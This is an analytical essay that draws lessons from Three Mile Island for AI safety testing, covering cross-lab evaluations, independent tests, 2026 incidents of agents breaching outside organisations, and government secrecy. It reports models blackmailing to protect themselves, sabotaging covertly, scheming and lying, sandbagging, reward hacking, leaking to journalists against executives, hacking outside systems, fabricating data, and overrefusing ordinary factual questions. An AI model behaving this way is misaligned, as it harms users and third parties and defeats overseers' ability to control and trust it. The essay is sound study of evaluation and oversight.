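Even a clear warning might have taken a long time to reach the control room at Three Mile Island. At Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, the analysts who screened reports from other stations had no nuclear training and no instructions on what to look for. A report could take months to reach the training department and then wait there for several more. The department held one two-hour class a year on the experience of other plants.

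### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

Metropolitan Edison had its own warning about a year before the accident, when the relief valve at the second reactor stuck open. The company responded by adding a light to the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

The accident began at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, probably because of trouble in the equipment that purified the plant's water. A relief valve opened and stuck open. The indicator light showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, and the operators believed it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The panel displayed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water but did not directly indicate that, at that combination, the water was boiling.

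The emergency pumps started automatically. As at Davis-Besse, the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer and cut the flow, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The full flow was more than the fuel could boil away, even after running at full power. The reduced flow might have been enough at Davis-Besse but fell far short here. The valve stayed open for over two hours. The Kemeny Commission concluded that, even with the valve open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone.

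The metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, and parts of the core may have passed 4,000°F (about 2,200°C). But very little of the dangerous material escaped. The Kemeny Commission put the release of radioactive iodine at 13 to 17 curies, about a thousandth of the first estimate for Windscale, which was itself low. One projection was an average of 0.7 cancer deaths from the accident among the two million people within 50 miles, which means about an even chance of no deaths. The main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental distress.

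### Why the industry did not learn

The American industry's failure looks much like the Soviet one. Three Mile Island's operators knew as little about the Davis-Besse incident as Chernobyl's knew about the 1975 Leningrad accident, although no American authority had concealed what caused the Davis-Besse incident. An industry can therefore lose such a warning without state secrecy. This weakens the case that secrecy was the main cause of the failure at Chernobyl, although it may still have made the failure worse.

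Poor analysis partly explains what happened in the United States. Engineers and regulators had spent years studying ruptures of very large pipes, and assumed that a plant able to survive one could survive anything smaller. But a small break develops slowly enough for operators to make it worse, whereas a large one happens so fast that machines must deal with it. The *Reactor Safety Study*, sponsored by the old Atomic Energy Commission, showed in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could do as much damage. Its figures implied that American reactors should already have had about one accident like Three Mile Island by 1979, but the NRC made no systematic use of the study in its design reviews.

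The regulator was also weak. Congress had split the NRC from the Atomic Energy Commission to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but the Kemeny Commission found that some of the old promotional attitude remained and that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC did not classify the relief valve as "safety-related", so neither the NRC's strict quality requirements nor Metropolitan Edison's quality program covered the part, which had already failed nine times.

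Other investigators blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but attributed their actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Mike Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* also defends them. Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, so he was defending his own crew as well. But two crews at different companies had misread the same instruments in the same way, which is good evidence that the problem wasn't just carelessness on one shift.

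### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to do what B&W and the NRC had failed to do. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*, INPO collects reports of problems at one plant and passes them to the owners of others. It also circulates solutions that have worked, which the NRC does not do. Its staff analyse events, visit each plant periodically to evaluate how well it is run, and accredit training programs.

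INPO is only partly independent. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utility executives make up its board, though it also has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry. INPO's evaluators need not have built the plant they visit or work for its owner, but they do work for an institute that the owners control. INPO also cannot order a repair. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, reported that the industry did not intend INPO to replace the NRC and that INPO had no legal authority over utilities.

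INPO does not publish its evaluations of individual plants. The argument is that workers will describe their mistakes more freely to colleagues from other plants if their accounts won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Executives also have a selfish reason to criticise one another and to take that criticism seriously. Three Mile Island lowered public confidence in the whole industry, so an accident at the worst-run utility could hurt all the others.

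The objection is that confidentiality protects the worst-run utility. People who live near its plant cannot find out that INPO considers it poor, and INPO has few other ways to press an executive who can ignore his colleagues' opinion. This would matter less if the NRC independently found and published the same problems. In 1990 two members of Congress asked GAO to check whether the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own oversight, and INPO's messages to utilities for its own notices. The members accepted that the evaluations could usefully supplement the regulator's work. If the NRC had relied on them instead, confidentiality would have hidden the regulator's work, as well as the industry's, from the public.

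### Whether safety improved

The United States has not had another core meltdown at a commercial power station, and luck probably doesn't explain this. The *Reactor Safety Study* implied about one accident like Three Mile Island per 400 years of reactor operation, a total that the 72 American reactors running in 1979 would have reached in under six years. At that rate, there should have been about eight more such accidents by now, and the chance of none would be well under one in a thousand. The study's estimate was rough, but it would have to be several times too high for luck to be a good explanation.

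INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to determine, because utilities also changed their training, procedures and control rooms after the accident, and the NRC changed its rules. There was no group of plants outside INPO for comparison.

Critics doubted that the regulator had improved at all. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) used the NRC's own data to argue that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. This is a serious criticism of the NRC, but it does not measure INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* counted 14 near misses at American plants in 2012, 10 in 2013 and 9 in 2014. The decline is encouraging, but with numbers this small it could easily be due to chance. The organisation also accused the NRC of improperly withholding information that would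 have revealed its uneven enforcement.

### Telling the public and telling other operators

Before 1979 the American nuclear industry was fairly open with the public, but operators did not share information effectively enough with one another. A citizen could learn that a valve had failed in Ohio but could do little with the information. The operators in Pennsylvania needed a brief instruction on when to leave the pumps running. Publishing the event did not give them one, because someone still had to work out the lesson, decide which plants it applied to and make sure their crews learned it.

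INPO passes warnings to other operators in confidence, and in principle it could do this well without publishing anything. But this confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking whether a utility has acted on a warning. A resident or a member of Congress who knows about a neglected defect can press for a repair, as Senator Glenn did with the bombers' missiles. Confidential sharing is therefore best for getting a warning to other operators, while public disclosure is more useful when an owner has received the warning and done nothing.

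### How quickly the causes came out

American officials did not inform the public well during the accident. On the first day the utility played down the damage, despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Later that week NRC officials alarmed people with the mistaken idea that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The Kemeny Commission attributed most of this to confusion and found no systematic cover-up.

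A public account of the ignored warnings at Three Mile Island appeared seven months after the accident, whereas a comparable account of Chernobyl took more than six years. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the accident. It held public hearings, questioned witnesses under oath and took more than 150 formal depositions. On 30 October 1979, it published the history of the warnings and criticized the manufacturer, the utility and the regulator as well as the operators. The commission still did not know the exact state of the core, which was too radioactive to inspect. Its records, enough to fill about 300 feet of shelves, were to go to the National Archives.

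## What AI developers find when they test each other's models

After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both found troubling behaviour, mostly of kinds the developers already knew about.

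More alarming evidence came in the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The first disclosure came from a company whose own systems had been attacked.

### The terms of the 2025 exercise

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the work, and OpenAI (2025) reports the other half. Each company used the public API, the connection available to outside programmers, so it was testing the other's models themselves rather than products such as ChatGPT, which can add instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of its own external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

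| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail and hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, attempts to defeat safeguards, factual errors and scheming |
| The models' written reasoning | Hidden from the testers | Visible to the testers |

The last row matters because o3, o4-mini and the Claude models can work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted it at length, but it kept its own models' reasoning private, so Anthropic had to leave out every test that relied on this text. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with Anthropic's testing software.

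All six models were already on sale, so the results came too late to delay a release. The companies showed each other their findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This probably made the reports more accurate, but it also gave each company a chance to argue for gentler wording.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Most of Anthropic's results came from an AI auditor, a variant of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The auditor started from 250 written scenarios, playing a user and inventing files, tools and companies for the model being tested to deal with. A standard Claude model then scored about 1,250 of the conversations, usually without any sign of which model had produced them. Bowman and colleagues warned that the scores meant little in themselves, because the choice of scenarios was fairly arbitrary, and that only clear differences between models were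 informative.

The models differed most clearly on misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks and make drugs and bombs when their instructions encouraged such help, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 helped with many of the same things but took more persuading, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. OpenAI's external filters might have stopped some of this in practice.

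In a milder case, a simulated investment firm asked GPT-4.1 to move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky products with high fees. The model did so and wrote a reassuring sales pitch for her. In its summary of the conversation, Claude wrote that her fees would rise by more than 3 percentage points, from about 0.97 percent to between 2.6 and 3.2 percent, but the difference between those figures is only 1.6 to 2.2 points. GPT-4.1 had reached the larger figure by adding other fees. The mistake doesn't excuse GPT-4.1, but it shows why researchers can't rely entirely on another model to read transcripts.

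Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the worst conversations, models encouraged people who seemed to be delusional. They typically suggested professional help at first but started encouraging the user after a few turns. This was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, but o3 did it too. In one conversation, a simulated cancer patient claimed that an oncologist was poisoning them, and the model never expressed any doubt, even as the story grew to include several murders and organised crime.

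All the models occasionally acted as whistleblowers, Claude Opus 4 slightly more often than the others. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives tried to overrule its changes, it emailed the evidence to journalists. Nobody had told it to, which makes this an alignment failure even if the cause was good. But the auditor had stressed the model's autonomy and left a list of press contacts where it could find them, so the setup partly prompted the behaviour.

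Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model can protect itself or its goals by doing harm. In these, o3 used blackmail in 9 percent of trials and o4-mini in 1 percent. The researchers had to change the scenarios for these two models, so the figures can't be compared directly with Claude's. They treated the results as proof that the models would do such things under some conditions, not as a measure of how often they would.

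The results on sabotage were harder to interpret. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model watches for suspicious behaviour. Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models, but mostly because it was generally more capable when run on Anthropic's software, which discarded the OpenAI models' reasoning between turns. The auditor's tests used a different setup, which Anthropic had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 percent of those conversations, almost certainly for that reason.

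Anthropic published no scores for strategic deception or self-preservation in the auditor's conversations, because the auditor often failed to set up these complicated scenarios properly and the judge lost track of the consequences of the model's actions. Bowman and colleagues saw little in these conversations that worried them, but the test was weakest on the alignment failures that would be most dangerous.

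### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI's most widely reported result was that Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The questions were difficult, and the models had no web access. Claude made few mistakes because it answered so few questions. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in one test, but also made more errors.

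On a second set of questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so Claude's caution did not make the answers it gave more reliable. At the same ratio, a model that refuses 70 percent of the questions makes 70 percent fewer mistakes than one that answers them all, but it also gives 70 percent fewer correct answers. This finding is useful to customers, but it does not show an alignment failure.

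Claude did well when a user tried to talk it out of its developer's instructions. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of protecting a password. In another test, models tutored students in mathematics and had to guide them without giving the answer. The most effective trick was to calmly claim to be a fellow tutor who wanted to see the solution, which fooled all but one model. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better on this test than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, so more reasoning does not always make a model harder to mislead.

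OpenAI then tried to defeat the models' safeguards with about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden questions. Claude seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but researchers who read a large selection of the apparent failures concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. In one example, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader marked Claude Sonnet 4's refusal as a success. It marked Claude Opus 4's answer as a failure, although the model had told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria.

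The tests most relevant to alignment used 13 simulated situations that OpenAI had designed with Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI models. Each test put a model under pressure to break a promise, fake its work or sabotage an experiment, then checked whether it lied about what it had done. OpenAI ran each test 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall, while Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more. The two companies' models performed almost equally, although researchers had built most of the situations around the weaknesses of a smaller OpenAI model.

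OpenAI's o3 usually wrote its plans to lie plainly in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception, so OpenAI's researchers found its reasoning harder to interpret. This difference matters to a developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI could discover it only because Anthropic had left Claude's reasoning visible.

### How much the developers already knew

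OpenAI wrote that it had found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. It said it was already working on misuse and sycophancy, and that GPT-5, which it had released by the time the reports appeared, had improved in both areas. A company that learns of a fault from a competitor has an obvious reason to say it was already working on it. The claim is credible here, at least in part, because OpenAI had already published evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to talk into forbidden answers.

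Whistleblowing by models comes closest to a new finding. OpenAI described it as one of several specialised subjects outside the priorities of its own tests. Anthropic looked for it because it had already seen Claude do it and had published the results. For the same reason, Anthropic looked for a stranger habit, in which models in very long conversations drifted into expressions of gratitude and spiritual poetry. It found this less often in all four OpenAI models than in Claude. A developer can warn its rivals about faults it has seen in its own models, much as one nuclear operator can warn another about a faulty valve.

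It is less clear how much Anthropic learned. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had revealed limitations in Claude and given them new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following. They had already published the blackmail results. Their later tests found that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the exchange.

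The exchange also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI's grader made mistakes with every model, but it made more with Claude because Claude more often responded to a bad request by redirecting it to something harmless. Anthropic found that its testing software worked poorly with other companies' models. Neither problem would have been as obvious to a developer testing only its own models.

### A second agreement that fell through

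Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, still hoped that joint tests would become regular. In its report, however, his team expected them to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because they took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. The team thought it more practical to publish tests for everyone to use.

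The companies later came close to a second agreement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* places the talks before the incidents of summer 2026. Rai (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, that under the proposed terms each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would not have kept data from the tests.

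Accounts differ on what happened next. Rai described the negotiations as still under way, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary of the reporting, so this is weak evidence, though it fits The Information's headline better than Rai's account does. The companies do not appear to have run a second exercise.

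Writing for investors, Ehsan guesses at several reasons why a company's lawyers might object to cross-lab testing. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, which is normally a trade secret. It can also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning could be used against it in court. That legal risk could also help cross-lab testing work, because it makes a warning much harder to ignore than the memorandum that managers at Babcock & Wilcox left unresolved before Three Mile Island.

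Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed broader testing in September 2026. He wanted the main American developers and three or four Chinese ones to test one another's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, but he admitted that his rivals had not accepted. Competition law may not be the obstacle. That month, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

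Researchers can also test public models without a special agreement between developers. In a study published on Anthropic's alignment blog, members of the company's fellowship program and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, gave more than 300,000 dilemmas to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each dilemma forced a model to choose between two principles it was supposed to follow. The models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. Testing public models avoids most of the legal trouble, but developers have no reason to relax their filters for these tests.

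### Tests by independent groups

A specialist firm can compare all the developers' models without competing with any of them. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, measured how often models exploited a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task, known as reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

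The rate of 0.8 percent implies that Gray Swan ran the scenarios many times, since one failure in 25 would be 4 percent. Even allowing for some error, the gap between 1 percent and 60 percent is very large. By contrast, OpenAI's scheming tests in 2025 found almost no difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These two companies, which had agreed to test each other, also did best in Gray Swan's comparison. Voluntary testing may therefore miss the developers who most need it.

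Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions. It also develops safety tests with Nvidia, which could have given it a reason to be lenient with Nvidia's models. But those models were among the worst performers, so there is no sign of leniency.

### Break-ins during tests

Developers' own disclosures revealed more serious behaviour than either kind of testing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

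Anthropic followed on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the Hugging Face revelations "sparked a wave of admissions", which also included the hacking of an Australian government website.

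The news from Hugging Face plausibly prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic disclosed its incidents two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, when the earliest was about three months old. But Anthropic could have found the problem independently and already been preparing to announce it. If one disclosure did lead to the other, then other developers could learn from it, as they could not from the 2025 exchange, what to look for in their own logs, which a rival with access only to public models could not have searched.

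The disclosures also led to outside investigations. On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the attack, and two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, published their own reports, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems, and METR measures what AI models can do.

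METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. Storing the answers more securely may therefore not be enough to fix the problem for OpenAI, because agents trying to understand the scoring may look for information about it anywhere.

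Cross-lab testing would probably have missed this behaviour. The 2025 exercise mostly tested one model at a time in simulated conversations, but the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together inside OpenAI's own test. The second agreement would have covered only commercial models, and neither company could have watched the other's internal tests.

OpenAI has since disclosed less dramatic cases, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. One agent searched for historical data using an access key that someone had left exposed, and when that failed, it made the data up. Another put files on the internet without permission so it could cite them in its answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has supported a formal process for reporting significant incidents to the government.

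A developer can disclose only what it has noticed, and it may leave out what it would rather not discuss. When California sued OpenAI in the autumn, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is the opposing party's allegation, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. Still, a court can compel a company to hand over records it would not have published.

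### Why a test can miss what matters

Even with better access, testers can be misled, because a model can behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, or the reverse. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that their artificial scenarios might draw out behaviour that would rarely matter in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to be sure that results meant much outside the test's particular settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. The Hugging Face attack showed that tests of such groups are also the most needed.

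Tests can also become too easy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of the scale on all the company's cybersecurity tests, so the tests could no longer track its progress. Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Transformer's *Going in blind* called such methods flimsy. The employees knew the work well, but they were judging their own company's product.

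Sharing tests among developers saves effort and makes results easier to compare. But it could weaken the tests, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on published questions. Developers who use the same tests may also miss the same defects. Los Alamos and Livermore face a similar problem when their weapons designers use the same computer code. A rival's private test is most useful when it differs from the developer's own, and it loses some of that value once everyone has it.

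A more troubling problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test can be worthless. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, researchers told o3 that they were measuring its capabilities and led it to believe that it would lose some of them if it did too well. In its reasoning, o3 decided to get some answers wrong on purpose and aim for exactly 50 percent.

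That example shows that a model can use knowledge of a test to distort the result, but it does not show how often models work out for themselves that they are being tested. Other evidence suggests that some do. In a password test, Claude Sonnet 4 suspected that its instructions were part of a deception and refused to follow them. METR's explanation of the Hugging Face attack is more direct evidence, because agents that try to learn how a test is scored have evidently recognised that someone is scoring them.

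Evaluators can look for this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but only if the developer lets them read it and it accurately reflects the model's thinking. OpenAI's trouble interpreting Claude Opus 4 shows that written reasoning can be inaccurate. A newer technique, recurrent depth, lets a model process a question repeatedly before it writes anything, which Mint reports can make the model harder to monitor.

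### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

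Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story, explains that information a company considers valuable property may also be needed to judge a risk.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories, but METR may publicly dispute a cut without revealing the removed text. METR is in a better position than the Penney committee was after the Windscale fire, because the committee's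 members had no say in who read their report.

Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.

OpenAI chose four groups for its first round, and each has a different task:

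- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

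These evaluators can see material that a rival with API access cannot, such as unfinished models, training data and records of past incidents. They could also find faults before a model's release, which the 2025 exercise could not do, but it is too early to judge whether they will.

The evaluators' independence is open to question because the companies choose them. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner, whereas an AI company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could invite someone else next time.

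METR's team at Anthropic also cannot see customer data, legally protected documents or, as a rule, the design of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the design, though it says it will generally try to share design details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work. These are reasonable precautions against a leak to a competitor, but they could conceal a safety problem. If a design feature such as recurrent depth makes a model harder to monitor, evaluators need to know about it, but they may not know enough to ask.

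## Secrecy in government testing of AI models

METR's evaluators at Anthropic work under company confidentiality rules. Since June 2026, the United States government has been setting up tests of AI models under state secrecy. These tests measure how well a model can attack or defend computers. They do not measure whether it deceives its developers, so they are evidence about secrecy in testing but not about a classified search for alignment failures.

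### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that lets testers compare models. The three departments are the Treasury, the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI-testing unit.

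The benchmark is supposed to establish how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets this threshold after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before this limited release, although news reports often describe them as coming before the later general release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

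The order is less clear about who decides when to share the results. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to mean that the director decides when to share. But "such a determination" fits designating a model better than sharing assessments, because the order uses "determine" for the threshold and not for the sharing. On that reading, the agencies would have to decide among themselves when to share.

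The order classifies the process but does not specify whether every assessment is also classified. If an assessment is classified, a developer's cleared staff could use it to fix their own model but could not lawfully warn a rival whose model might have the same fault.

Limiting the tests to cyber capabilities follows a wider change in American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent move away from AI safety (which includes aligning models with human values) and towards protecting AI and other systems from attack. A cyber test could still expose an alignment failure by accident, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

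Whether the testers noticed would depend on what they recorded. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss any serious mistake the agent makes along the way. Similarly, a benchmark that records only whether a model broke into its target would not show that the model went through somebody else's computer to get there.

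### The center that stopped publishing

The government's main testing unit was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies, according to the report. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible.

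The White House did not confirm this. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by 8 November the center had stopped publishing its research. The halt is therefore well supported, but the accounts of the instruction and the reasons for it come from anonymous sources.

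Disorder at the center may also explain why the reports stopped in June. The center receives $10 million a year and has lost staff. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. But the replacement was probably still there in June, so the reports probably did not stop for lack of a director.

Budd's letter of 26 June cites two of the center's earlier reports, from September 2025 and May 2026, which evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd argued that such reports helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave American researchers findings to build on. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

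The center had never had to publish much about American models. According to the Congressional Research Service, its parent institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The information that outsiders lost had depended on the goodwill of officials and companies.

The DeepSeek reports also make the security explanation for the halt more believable. They put a foreign competitor in a bad light, so an administration that cared only about publicity would have wanted more of them. Some critics nevertheless told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Others thought this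 might bring the center more prominence and money.

### Why a government might keep its tests secret

The *Journal*'s sources linked the halt to fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Because of the danger, Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in software.

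Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that hostile groups could use detailed cyber tests to measure and improve their own systems. If testers publicly reported that a certain model could break into a common type of industrial controller, attackers would also learn which equipment to target and which model to steal, perhaps months before the owners had repaired anything. The June order also created a clearinghouse to find such weaknesses and coordinate repairs, which it could hardly do if every discovery became public at once.

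An intelligence agency has a further interest in secrecy. A commentator for Semafor argued that early access to the models gives the United States a head start on new methods of attack and defence, and no government would want to share that advantage with its adversaries. Budd accepted much of this in his letter, which praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged that foreign states might steal American models or tamper with their training data.

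Secret questions also make tests better. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the center and unveiled it on 28 October. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell said it was essential to use questions no model had seen. Scale did publish the results of testing about 30 models on the 600 questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

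DualChem shows that testers can withhold their questions and still publish a finding about how models behave. It came from the center's partner, so it does not mean that the center had resumed publishing its own evaluations.

There are very strong arguments for keeping test questions, attack methods and unfixed weaknesses secret. The arguments are weaker for a finding that a model exceeded its instructions or hid what it had done. An attacker might find some use for such a finding, but other developers could use it to check their own models. Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

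### The British practice

Britain's AI Security Institute is also a government body that handles dangerous material, but it began publishing some of its results early on. In May 2024 it reported how five models had performed in its tests, identifying them only by colour. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly described trends across many models. One chapter covered the risk of losing control of AI, including whether models could copy themselves or deliberately hide their abilities.

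The institute does not publish everything, and readers cannot tell how much it leaves out. Its budget is about eight times the American center's, so it can do more work of every kind. But it has shown that officials can publish some of a test's results without publishing the whole test, by concealing a model's name or combining the results of several models.

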